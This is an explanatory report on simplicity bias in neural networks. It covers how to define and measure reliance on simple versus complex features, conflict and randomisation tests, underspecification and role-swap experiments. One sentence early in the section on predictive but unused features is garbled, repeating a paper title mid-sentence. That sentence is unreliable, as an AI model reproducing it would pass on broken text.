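# Simple and complex features in neural networks: which one decides, and how to test the order

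## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. One common use is classification, in which the network assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The training examples usually allow more than one way to get the label right. In photographs of cows, the network can use the animal's shape, but it can usually use the grass as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach.

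When trained networks can predict a label from either a simple property or a complex one, they tend to use the simple one, even if the complex one predicts the label as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. How strong it is, and whether anything reverses it, depends a good deal on the definitions of "simple", "use" and "predict".

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset that combines two such properties in each image. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animal and vehicle pictures. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. The training set has 50,000 images and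 the test set has 10,000.

A classifier for these images passes the pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers (activations) from those of the layer before. The final layer outputs a score for each class, called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Logits hold more information than the label because a change to the image can narrow the gap between the two highest logits without changing the label.

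Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. A loss function measures the mismatch between the network's scores and the true labels as a single number. For each weight, the computer works out which direction of change would lower that number, then moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time with another batch of images. Nothing in the procedure is specific to digits or photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes standard training as favoring features only for how well they correlate with the label. So a preference for simple features must come from the architecture, the starting weights, or the path that gradient descent takes.

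Accuracy, the share of correct labels, gives little information about which half of the image the network used. A confusion matrix gives more detail by counting the images for each combination of true class (along one side of the table) and predicted class (along the other). Suppose a researcher re-pairs the halves at random and shows the network 1,000 cars and 1,000 trucks, half of each with a zero and half with a one. A network that classifies by the photograph puts all 2,000 on the diagonal, while one that classifies by the digit puts 500 in each cell, roughly the same as random guessing. Sorting the same predictions by digit instead of true class distinguishes the digit network from random guessing, because the digit network's counts move to the diagonal while random guesses stay spread roughly evenly across the cells.

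### Feature, predictive power, availability and reliance

A feature is a property of the input or, formally, a function that takes an input and returns a number. Ilyas and colleagues use this definition and give furriness as an example. The definition is broad enough to include functions that no person would think to name. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say the term is vague in practice and that researchers get around this by building datasets whose features they know beforehand. The digit-and-photograph images are one example. Some work, including *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024), instead uses "feature" to mean a direction in the activations of a trained network. Such a direction can correspond closely to a property of the image, but this has to be shown.

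Predictive power is how often a feature, used alone in the best way, gives the right label on a stated set of data. Ilyas and colleagues use a similar measure, the average of the label times the feature, with labels written as −1 and +1. For a feature that also takes only those two values, this average equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples on which feature and label agree, so 90% agreement gives 0.8. Predictive power depends on the set of data. On the images of Shah and colleagues, the digit has a predictive power of 100%. Randomly re-pairing the digits with the photographs, and taking the labels from the photographs, lowers it to 50% without changing how any digit looks.

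Availability is how easily a given kind of network extracts and uses a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies it in two ways on artificial data. Amplification multiplies the feature's signal by a constant, much like printing a digit larger. Nesting passes the feature through a number of random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo to recover it. Amplification leaves the rule that connects feature and label as simple as before, which is a reason to treat availability and complexity as separate properties. Availability also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons, and it learned to use their position in the picture. They note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this.

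Reliance is how much a network's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure it by switching one variable's values between examples and dividing the loss after the switch by the loss before it. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. If a network fits its data almost perfectly, the original loss is near zero, so even a small increase in loss makes the ratio very large. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead shuffle one feature across the test set and measure the drop in accuracy. When two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier would use both, so Hermann and colleagues subtract that classifier's reliance as a baseline and count only the remainder as bias.

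Reliance is a property of a particular trained model, not of the data. Fisher and colleagues stress that models with nearly the same accuracy may rely on quite different variables.

### Predictive but unused, represented but unused

The photograph in the running example shows how far predictive power and reliance can come apart. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports a digit-and-photograph network that kept *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022)

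 to a simple pair of tests: its accuracy was 97.44% with an average photograph in place of the real one, and 51.92% with an average digit. Morwani and colleagues build the same contrast into their definition of simplicity bias. It is not enough that the network depends on only part of the input. A second model, trained on the part that the first one leaves out, must also reach high accuracy, since otherwise there was nothing there to miss.

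A feature can also be present inside the network without affecting the output. Researchers usually look for such a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the feature from the activations of a finished network. If the probe succeeds, the feature is decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives several reasons why this does not show that the network uses the feature: the probe may have detected something merely correlated with it, later layers may never use the information, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

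*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from networks that count objects in images. These networks have a separate set of activations for each patch of the image. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the patches that contain objects, but replacing those patches' activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

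How strongly a network represents a feature is also a poor guide to whether it relies on that feature. Lampinen (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features at once, and the simpler ones took up more of the activations even when the network had learned all of them equally well. An unused feature also doesn't always survive training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) finds signs, on digit-and-photograph data, that training can erase information about the photograph that the random starting weights had preserved.

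### What makes one feature simpler than another

Most people would agree that telling a zero from a one is simpler than telling a car from a truck, but turning that judgement into a measure is harder. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews the definitions of simplicity in use and finds no consensus.

Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces in the decision boundary, the surface that separates one predicted class from the other. If a feature's values lie along a line, with one class on the left and the other on the right, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate over five regions, the classifier needs four cuts. The count is exact for artificial data, but Paren notes that it is hard to obtain for other data. Shah and colleagues apply the ranking to digits and photographs by analogy.

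In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measure how well a linear probe can decode a feature from an untrained network. With images of coloured, textured shapes, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, in both architectures they tested. The measure requires a network and labelled images, but no theory of the feature. Its results apply only to the kind of network tested.

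Morwani and colleagues favour measuring the simplicity of a network's function by the dimension of the input projection it depends on. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and its projection is the part that lies along a few chosen directions in that space. The test combines this part of one image with the remainder of another. If the output always matches that of the first image, the network depends only on those directions, and fewer directions mean a simpler function.

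Paren works with parities. The input is a string of d bits, about half of which belong to a hidden subset, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in that subset is odd. The learner has to find the subset. A 10-bit string has 252 candidate subsets and a 20-bit string has 184,756, so the number of bits controls the difficulty.

Marty and colleagues measure a rule's complexity by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Their theory treats learning as compression, with a total description length of L + N·D, where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. A complex rule c gives a shorter total than a simple rule s once N exceeds (L_c − L_s) / (D_s − D_c). If the complex rule is 900 bits longer and saves 0.3 bits per example, the switch comes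 at 3,000 examples. If both rules predict perfectly, as the digit and the photograph do in principle, the complex rule saves nothing and the switch never comes. They estimate L by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up the excess error on the next examples, so "simple" in practice means "learnable from few examples".

Fel and colleagues measure how much computation a network needs to extract a feature. They fit linear probes to each layer. A feature that the probes can read from the early layers onwards gets a low complexity score, and one that they can read only at the end gets a high score. They illustrate the idea with an encrypted image. Encryption destroys no information, since anyone with the key can undo it, but it makes the contents far harder to extract.

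These measures can disagree, for example when the label is the parity of a hidden subset of ten bits in a 20-bit input. The label depends only on the number of ones in the subset, which is a single direction in the input, so by dimension the feature is as simple as a straight cut. But the label flips ten times along that direction, so separating the classes takes ten cuts. Naming the subset takes under 18 bits, so the description is very short if the language already has a word for parity. Yet parities are among the standard hard cases for gradient descent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the general point that a complexity measure amounts to a choice of description language, because at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, and the language determines which rules those are.

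Polynomial degree, which *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes as a practical measure of simplicity, has a similar problem, because two functions of the same degree can take very different times to learn. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) compares a parity, the product of d variables, with a "staircase", the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to the same product. Both have degree d, but the time needed to learn the parity grows exponentially with d, while the time needed to learn the staircase grows only polynomially because each term helps with the next.

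Paren expects the various measures of simplicity to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. That seems likely for digits and photographs. But much of the evidence on simplicity bias comes from constructed functions, so researchers reporting a result about "simple" features need to specify which measure they used.

With that proviso, simplicity bias in its general form means that, among the features that predict the label in training, a network trained by gradient descent relies on the simpler ones more than their predictive power warrants. Shah and colleagues also describe an extreme form, in which the network relies only on the simplest feature and its output does not respond to the others. Neither form means that other solutions can't be found. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do respond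 to the photograph.

### Three orders that go by the name of hierarchy

Writers who speak of a "feature hierarchy" may have any of three orders in mind.

The priority order ranks features by which one the output follows when they point to different labels. One test is to show the network a zero joined to a truck and see which class it predicts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model's behaviour on conflicting samples shows a stronger mistaken reliance on the first. This report mainly uses "reliance" in this sense, which bears most directly on what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

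Learning order is when a network learns each feature during training. Networks tend to learn simple features first, but Qiu and colleagues found that the phases overlapped in their staircase tasks, with the network learning both features at once. Learning order also explains only part of the difference in how strongly a network represents the two features. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrows that difference but does not eliminate it.

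The construction order describes which features the network computes from which others. An outline detector may feed a wheel detector, which feeds a car detector. Neither the digit nor the photograph is built from the other, but one can still take priority. In a staircase, by contrast, the higher terms build on the lower ones.

These senses are easy to confuse. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) describes networks as considering features "sequentially", from simplest to most complex, like a decision tree. The evidence is a pattern in the predicted labels, which supports a claim about which features take priority but doesn't establish whether the network processes them in that order internally.

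### Two questions about trading places

Whether a simple and a complex feature are interchangeable is really two questions, and they call for different experiments.

One question about networks trained from scratch is whether the results mirror each other when the simple and complex features swap roles. Du pairs digits with photographs so that one determines the full label and the other only narrows it down. In one arrangement, the digit 1 appears only with cars and cats, so the digit reduces four labels to two and the photograph determines which of the two is correct. In the reverse arrangement, the digit determines the label, and each kind of photograph appears with several digits. Suppose a network trained on the first arrangement is tested on pairings absent from training, and it stays within the labels the digit allows and uses the photograph to choose between them. The results would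 mirror each other if a network trained on the second arrangement stayed within the labels the photograph allows and used the digit to choose. If the digit instead decided every label on the new pairings, the features would have swapped roles but the priority order would be unchanged. Du's statement that "the roles of complex features and simple features can not be interchanged" explains why the paper reports two scores for every dataset and is not a finding about networks.

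The other question is whether a trained network that relies on the digit switches to the photograph when it is trained further on images where only the photograph predicts the label, and how much reliance on the digit remains. This further training can adjust all the weights or just the last layer. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) compares networks by which changes to the input leave their outputs the same, and shows that plain retraining can fail to remove reliance on an unwanted feature.

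Which feature a network learns to rely on and how hard it is to switch the network to another feature afterwards are separate questions. Networks trained from random weights might always favour the digit, yet still be easy to switch to the photograph if they retain enough information about it. Two features of equal complexity should give symmetric results in training, but a network that had settled on one could still be hard to switch to the other.

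## Why accuracy does not show which feature decides

If every feature in the training data predicts the label perfectly, a network can score 100% with any of them, so the score doesn't show which one it used. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because the features coincide there too. In the star-and-moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, at least three rules give the right label: using the object's outline, using its position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Telling these rules apart requires pictures on which they give different answers. For instance, if the objects are drawn at random sizes, counting white pixels no longer works reliably, but the other two rules still do.

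### The diagonal dataset

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to address this problem in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They took the idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people can change the rule they use to sort cards.

Two features, colour and shape, with three values each give a three-by-three grid of possible images. The training set contains only the images on the diagonal. For example, every red object might be a square with label 1, every green object an ellipse with label 2, and every blue object a triangle with label 3. Colour and shape then each predict the label with 100% accuracy. The same construction works for K features with L values each.

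The test uses the whole grid, and Scimeca and colleagues score the same predictions once for each feature. The colour score counts a prediction as right if it matches the label that goes with the colour, and the shape score does the same for the shape. In general, the score of a network f on feature k is

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) · Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k],

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations of values, X is an image with the given combination, and i_k is its value on feature k. A network scores 1 on feature k only if its output equals i_k on practically every image. In that case it scores exactly 1/L on every other feature, because i_k and another feature's value happen to be equal in one combination out of L. So no network can score 100% on two features at once.

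With three values, 1/L is 33.3%, the same score as random guessing over the whole three-by-three grid. A pure colour network scores 33.3% on shape without guessing, because its answers match the shape everywhere on the diagonal and nowhere else. A network that gets the diagonal right and guesses everywhere else scores 3/9 + (6/9)(1/3), or about 56%, on both features. That network's score gets closer to 33.3% as features are added, and is about 36% with four features of three values each.

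The same point holds for the network's weights. Let Θ_diag be the set of weight settings that classify every diagonal image correctly, and let Θ_colour and Θ_shape be the sets that classify the whole grid correctly by colour and by shape. Both smaller sets lie inside Θ_diag, and they don't overlap, since an image with colour 1 and shape 2 can't receive both labels. The training loss is equally low throughout Θ_diag, so its final value doesn't favour either smaller set over the other.

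The smaller sets also do not fill Θ_diag. The three-by-three grid has six cells off the diagonal, and a network could give each of them any of three labels, so there are 729 ways to complete the grid. One of these follows colour and one follows shape. With four features, the number of completions is 3^78, or about 10^37. Most of them match no rule that anyone would write down, but some are mixtures, such as following colour for large objects and shape for small ones.

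### What the networks relied on

Scimeca and colleagues ran the experiment on two datasets. DSprites contains simple computer-drawn objects, to which they added colour, and UTKFace contains face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each feature had three values on DSprites and two on UTKFace. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. They trained each kind of network from ten different sets of starting weights.

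On DSprites, all three scored near 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the Vision Transformer necessarily scored 33.3% on scale, shape and orientation, but ResNet20 also responded somewhat to scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. The results varied little between most runs.

When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive features, so that it varied at random, scale took its place and the order of the rest stayed the same. A network that scores no better than 33.3% on scale may therefore have been able to learn scale, and would have done so if colour had not already predicted the label.

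On the face images, ethnicity scored highest, followed by gender and age, but no feature dominated. When the researchers left out ethnicity, gender became the leading feature. None of the three scores was high enough to explain why the networks classified the diagonal images perfectly, and Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. Similar problems have occurred in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were actually smelling the paint.

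An unlabelled feature is plausible, but the scores don't require one. A network that follows the majority of the three features would label every diagonal image correctly. With two-valued features, each feature disagrees with the other two in two of the eight combinations, so the network would score 75% on each feature. A better test would compare faces of the same age group, gender and ethnicity. A network following the majority should give them all the same label, whereas one using an unlabelled feature would give them different labels.

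### Are colour solutions more abundant?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution occupies. Training on the diagonal set almost never produces a network that follows orientation, so they made one by training on the whole grid with orientation labels. They did the same for the other features, then explored the weights around each solution.

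Near the colour solution, the loss on the diagonal images stayed low over a wide region, while near the orientation solution it rose steeply. The researchers also added random changes of increasing size to a solution's weights, retrained the network for 50 passes through the data, and recorded how large a change made it follow a different feature. A colour network went back to following colour even after large changes. Networks that started near the other solutions shifted towards following colour as the changes grew. The researchers then connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curved path along which the loss on the diagonal images stayed near zero. The network's behaviour switched once along the path, fairly abruptly, close to the orientation end.

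Why should colour solutions take up more room? The proposed answer is that colour is simpler. As a measure of complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the labels for a feature with under 1% error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This is exactly the order in which ResNet20 favoured them. The theoretical link is a bound on the probability p(f) that a network with random weights computes a function f:

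p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f (not the number of features, as above), and a and b are constants with a positive. Every additional 1/a bits of description halves the bound.

This argument has two gaps. The bound is only an upper limit, so it makes complex functions rare but doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common. It also applies to weights drawn at random, which is not how gradient descent chooses them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the "volume hypothesis", an assumption that would fill the second gap. Under this hypothesis, the architecture gives simple functions more volume in weight space, and training lands in low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume.

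The evidence on the volume hypothesis is mixed, and it mostly concerns accuracy on new images, not the choice between features. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier tests with opposite results. In one, researchers drew random weights until a network fit a training set of at most 32 examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. The other test estimated volumes for networks with much more training data and found that solutions that do well on new data often occupy most of the space. Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes for small networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images, and the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. Volume may therefore be a reasonable guide to what training finds only when there is plenty of training data.

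One of the measurements on DSprites doesn't fit the account. Solutions based on shape could withstand larger random changes than solutions based on scale, yet trained networks favoured scale. Scimeca and colleagues say that the sizes of these changes "largely" follow the preference order, but a small discrepancy in size could mean an enormous one in volume. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, about the number of parameters in a standard ResNet20, increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by more than 10^1,000. The size of a random change is probably a bad measure of volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that naive estimates from random directions tend to be millions of orders of magnitude too small, and they got better estimates by sampling the flatter directions more heavily.

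The ranking may also depend on the network's settings, not only on the features. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports an experiment on coloured digits in which both the colour and the digit predicted a numerical label. Changing the activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) and the scale of the weights made the networks rely less on colour and more on the digit. Scimeca and colleagues found the same ranking in three architectures and suggest that it depends only on the nature of the features, but the architectures may share a ranking because their usual settings give them a similar bias.

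### Four rules with the same training score

A smaller example shows what each kind of test can establish. Let A and B be two features that take the values +1 and −1, and suppose that in training both always equal the label. Consider four rules, where "sign" means +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and a rule guesses at random if its total is zero:

- A alone
- B alone
- sign(2A + B)
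- sign(A + B)

In a conflict test, A and B have opposite values. Randomising replaces one feature's value with the value from a random example, so that feature still matches the label half the time by chance. Removal sets one feature to zero. For the conflict test, the table shows how often each rule follows A. For the other tests, it shows how often each rule gets the label right when the feature left intact still equals the label.

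| Rule | Training | Conflict: follows A | A randomised | B randomised | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| B alone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| sign(2A + B) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| sign(A + B) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The conflict test and the randomising test give the same information here. If a rule follows A in a share c of conflicts, randomising A makes the two features agree half the time and conflict half the time, so the accuracy is 1 − c/2. Randomising B gives an accuracy of (1 + c)/2. Both tests therefore measure c, and the second result is not independent confirmation of the first. On real images the two tests can differ, because randomising a feature may also disturb other properties of the image that were correlated with it.

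"A alone" and sign(2A + B) get identical results on both tests because B is too weak to change the label while A is present. Their results differ only when A is removed. "A alone" then scores at chance, while sign(2A + B) uses B and gets everything right.

The other way to tell them apart is by the size of the score. For "A alone", the score is +1 or −1 whatever B is. For the weighted sum, its size is 3 when the features agree and 1 when they conflict. A conflict test that records logits can therefore detect some reliance on B that a test recording only labels would miss.

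A conflict test is enough to support the claim that A has priority over B, but not that the network ignores B. To establish this extreme form of simplicity bias, a researcher also needs to remove a feature or examine the scores.

An even split between A and B can also have several causes. A network might add the two features, or it might choose one at random for each image and follow that one alone. Both rules would follow A in 50% of conflicts and score 75% when either feature is randomised. With A removed, however, the random-choice rule would score 75%, whereas sign(A + B) would score 100%. A group of ten networks, five of which follow A alone and five B alone, would have the same averages as the random-choice rule, but the results for individual networks would show the difference.

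### Taking features in order or adding them up

Du's decision-tree picture, reduced to two features, is a sequential rule that follows A and uses B only when A is zero. If each feature can be −1, 0 or +1, this rule always gives the same label as the sign of 2A + B. When A is nonzero, it contributes 2 or −2 to the sum, which B can't outweigh. When A is zero, B decides. A test that looks only at labels therefore can't separate the two rules on any of the nine possible inputs.

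Research on human choice has long studied this equivalence. A lexicographic rule checks features in a fixed order and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options, just as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. A well-known example is "take-the-best", which predicts which of two options scores higher on some criterion by checking the most reliable cue first and moving to the next only if the options tie. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) reports a theorem by Martignon and Hoffrage that, for cues with two values, a weighted sum gives the same order as a lexicographic rule if each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

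Decisions therefore reveal very little about the weights. If A and B each take two values, for example, the sums 2A + B and 100A + B always give the same label as each other. With many features, a weighted sum also needs very unequal weights to imitate a strict order exactly. If each weight is half the one before, the first of 20 weights is more than 500,000 times the last.

The rules can give different outputs when feature strengths vary by degree. Suppose A = 0.3 and B = −1. The sequential rule follows A and outputs +1. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the weighted rule outputs −1.

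One such input rules out 2A + B, but not weighted addition in general, since 4A + B would also give +1. For A to decide whenever it is present, its weight must exceed the largest strength of B divided by the smallest nonzero strength of A. If B can be as strong as 1 and A as weak as 0.1, the weight must be above 10. If A can be arbitrarily weak, no finite weight is enough. Kohli and Jedidi give the corresponding condition for comparisons between options whose features have any finite number of levels. They also cite Debreu's 1954 result that when two or more features vary continuously, no single numerical score can reproduce a lexicographic ordering of the options.

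The usual network layers compute continuous functions, so a tiny change in the input can't make the score jump. The strict sequential rule requires a jump, because when B = −1 it outputs −1 if A is exactly zero and +1 if A is even slightly positive. A network can at best approximate this rule by treating A as zero when its magnitude is below some threshold.

One test is to vary the strengths of both features and find where the answer flips. If the score is 2A + B, the answer flips at A = 0.5 when B = −1 and at A = 0.25 when B = −0.5. Under a sequential rule with a threshold, the answer flips at the same strength of A in both cases. The test can mislead if an early layer turns a weak A into an all-or-nothing signal and a later layer adds B to it. The answers would then fit a sequential rule, although the score would still change with B.

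In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a tag, "(Reward: 5)", always marked the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions. This conflict test alone does not rule out that the models used only the tag. But without the tags, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average, compared with 20% for guessing among five options, so they could also use the content of the question.

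The scores show more about how the tag and the content combine. For one model, Qwen3, the average margin of a particular wrong option over the right one was −13.4 without tags, −23.7 with the tag on the right option and +22.9 with the tag on the wrong one. If the two influences added up, content would favor the right option by 13.4 and the tag would favor the option it was on by 10.3. Moving the tag to the wrong option would then have given a margin of −3.1, and the right option would still have won. Instead, the two tagged margins are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as if content counted for about 0.4 when a tag was present and 13.4 when it wasn't.

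That is close to what "tag first, content if there is no tag" predicts. But the margins would look much the same if the model gave the tag a very large weight, added the content, and passed the total through a step that levels off at around 23. Varying the strength of the tag might separate these accounts. Jia and Wu did something similar by changing the word in the tag at test time without changing the trained model. Qwen3 followed the misplaced tag on 97% of questions with "Reward", 81% with the nonsense word "Florp", 55% with "Temperature" and 23% with "Cost". When the tag is weak enough, something else evidently decides the answer. But because the strength of each word is unknown, the percentages don't show whether tag and content trade off smoothly or whether the model either recognises the tag or doesn't on each question.

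The same experiments show that test results depend on how a feature's information is removed. Putting "(Reward: 5)" on every option makes the tag uninformative without deleting it. Qwen3 and Llama still scored 80% and 74% under this condition, but Gemma fell to 37%. A researcher who tested Gemma only this way might conclude that it had never learned to answer the questions, although it did well without the tags.

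### Underspecification

The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. In the example with A and B, both features equal the label in training, so a weighted sum w_A·A + w_B·B equals (w_A + w_B) times the label. The model therefore classifies every training example correctly as long as w_A + w_B is positive, even if it gives A the wrong sign, as −A + 2B does.

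D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology with the same structure. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. This rate is 0.3 per day both for β = 0.5 and D = 5 and for β = 0.4 and D = 10, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. Yet in the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

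To detect underspecification, the researchers train a model repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and run the models on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to expose differences between them. Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Language models that had to decide which person a pronoun referred to all had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

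D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases in which the unwanted feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so every well-trained model should learn it. If the defect varies from one seed to the next, that gain in accuracy can't fully explain it.

Agreement between seeds does not show that the data determined which feature the networks use, because it can also come from a shared simplicity bias. In the diagonal dataset, accuracy leaves the choice between colour and shape open, yet the networks consistently used colour. Seeds seem more likely to differ when the competing features are about equally easy to learn, though neither set of experiments tests this directly.

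In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a case where the outcome varied. They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied either both or neither of two rules. The counting rule requires as many opening as closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires the brackets to close in the proper order. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as `)(`. Many networks fell into two clusters, one that accepted nearly all of these strings and one that rejected most of them. Which cluster a network fell into depended on its depth, the random seed, and weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

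A third cluster of networks followed neither rule and accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have mislabelled half of the invalid strings in training, so the networks can't have reached 99% accuracy there by following it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A conflict test thus shows which rule a network follows on conflicting inputs, but concluding that it uses the same rule on ordinary inputs requires a further assumption.

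## Swapping the roles of the simple and the complex feature

A conflict test shows which of two features has priority in one trained network, but the result might depend on the role each feature had in training. Perhaps networks give priority to whichever feature narrows down the labels, and the digit has priority only because it had that role. Du's role swap tests this explanation, which predicts that exchanging the roles would also exchange the priority.

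### Imbalanced label coupling

Du built the training sets with imbalanced label coupling, in which each class from one collection appears with two classes from the other. Shah and colleagues had matched digits and photographs one to one.

The MNIST-CIFAR dataset has four labels (automobile, cat, dog and truck), and the photograph determines the label. The digit 1 appears only with automobiles and cats, and the other digit only with dogs and trucks. In CIFAR-MNIST, one of four digits determines the label, and each of two kinds of photograph appears with two of those digits. The first half of each dataset's name is the coarse feature, which narrows the four labels to two, and the second half is the fine feature, which determines the label exactly.

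The test set contains every combination of the two coarse classes and four fine classes, which makes eight kinds of test image, or cells. Four of these appeared in training and four are new, such as a dog with a 1. The fine feature still sets the correct label, so the right answer for that image is "dog".

Du made a second pair of datasets from digits and four fixed patches, each black with one white corner. The digit is the simpler feature when paired with a photograph but the more complex one when paired with a patch. In Patch-MNIST, the patch is the coarse feature and the digit is the fine one. MNIST-Patch reverses these roles.

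### What a mirror image would look like

If the digit determines which pair of classes the MNIST-CIFAR network chooses from, the network must label an image of a dog with a 1 as either "automobile" or "cat". "Cat" is more likely because a dog looks more like a cat than an automobile.

Suppose the CIFAR-MNIST training images pair one kind of photograph with the digits 0 and 1 and the other kind with 2 and 3, and a test image pairs a photograph of the first kind with a 2. The mirror-image prediction would be 0 or 1, but the network will predict 2 if the digit has priority regardless of its role.

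Du summarises each network's behaviour with two scores. The Prediction Consistency Score (PCS) is ordinary accuracy averaged over the four labels:

PCS = (1/4) · Σ CM(y, y) / N_y,

where CM(y′, y) is the number of images with true label y that the network labels y′, and N_y is the number of images with true label y. The other score is the Average Hierarchical Classification Accuracy (AHCA), the average of a quantity HCA:

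HCA = (s − c) / (1 − c).

Here s is the share of images given the more common of the two labels the coarse feature allows. The constant c is the share expected from guessing between those two labels, which is 1/2, so HCA = 2s − 1.

For images of a dog with the digit 1, the digit is compatible with the labels "automobile" and "cat". Du's network classified 99.00% of these images as "cat", so s = 0.99 and HCA = (0.99 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.98. Under PCS, all of these "cat" classifications are wrong.

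Du's formula for AHCA is loosely stated. It defines HCA for each true label and averages over the four labels, but the allowed pair also depends on the coarse feature, which differs between images with the same label. The reported values fit if HCA is computed separately in each of the eight cells and then averaged. In MNIST-Patch, the four familiar cells score 1. The four new cells score −1, because the network never gives a label that the digit allows, so the average is 0, which matches the reported 0.00%. Pooling all the dogs in MNIST-CIFAR would give s = 0.5 and a score near 0, because about half would be labelled "cat" and half "dog", but Du reports 93.65%. Using only the familiar cells would give 100% for MNIST-Patch instead of 0.00%, because the network always follows the patch.

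With this reading, four idealised rules would score as follows.

| Rule | AHCA | PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse feature selects the pair, fine feature selects within it | 100% | 50% |
| Fine feature alone | 0% | 100% |
| Coarse feature alone, guessing within the pair | 0% | 25% |
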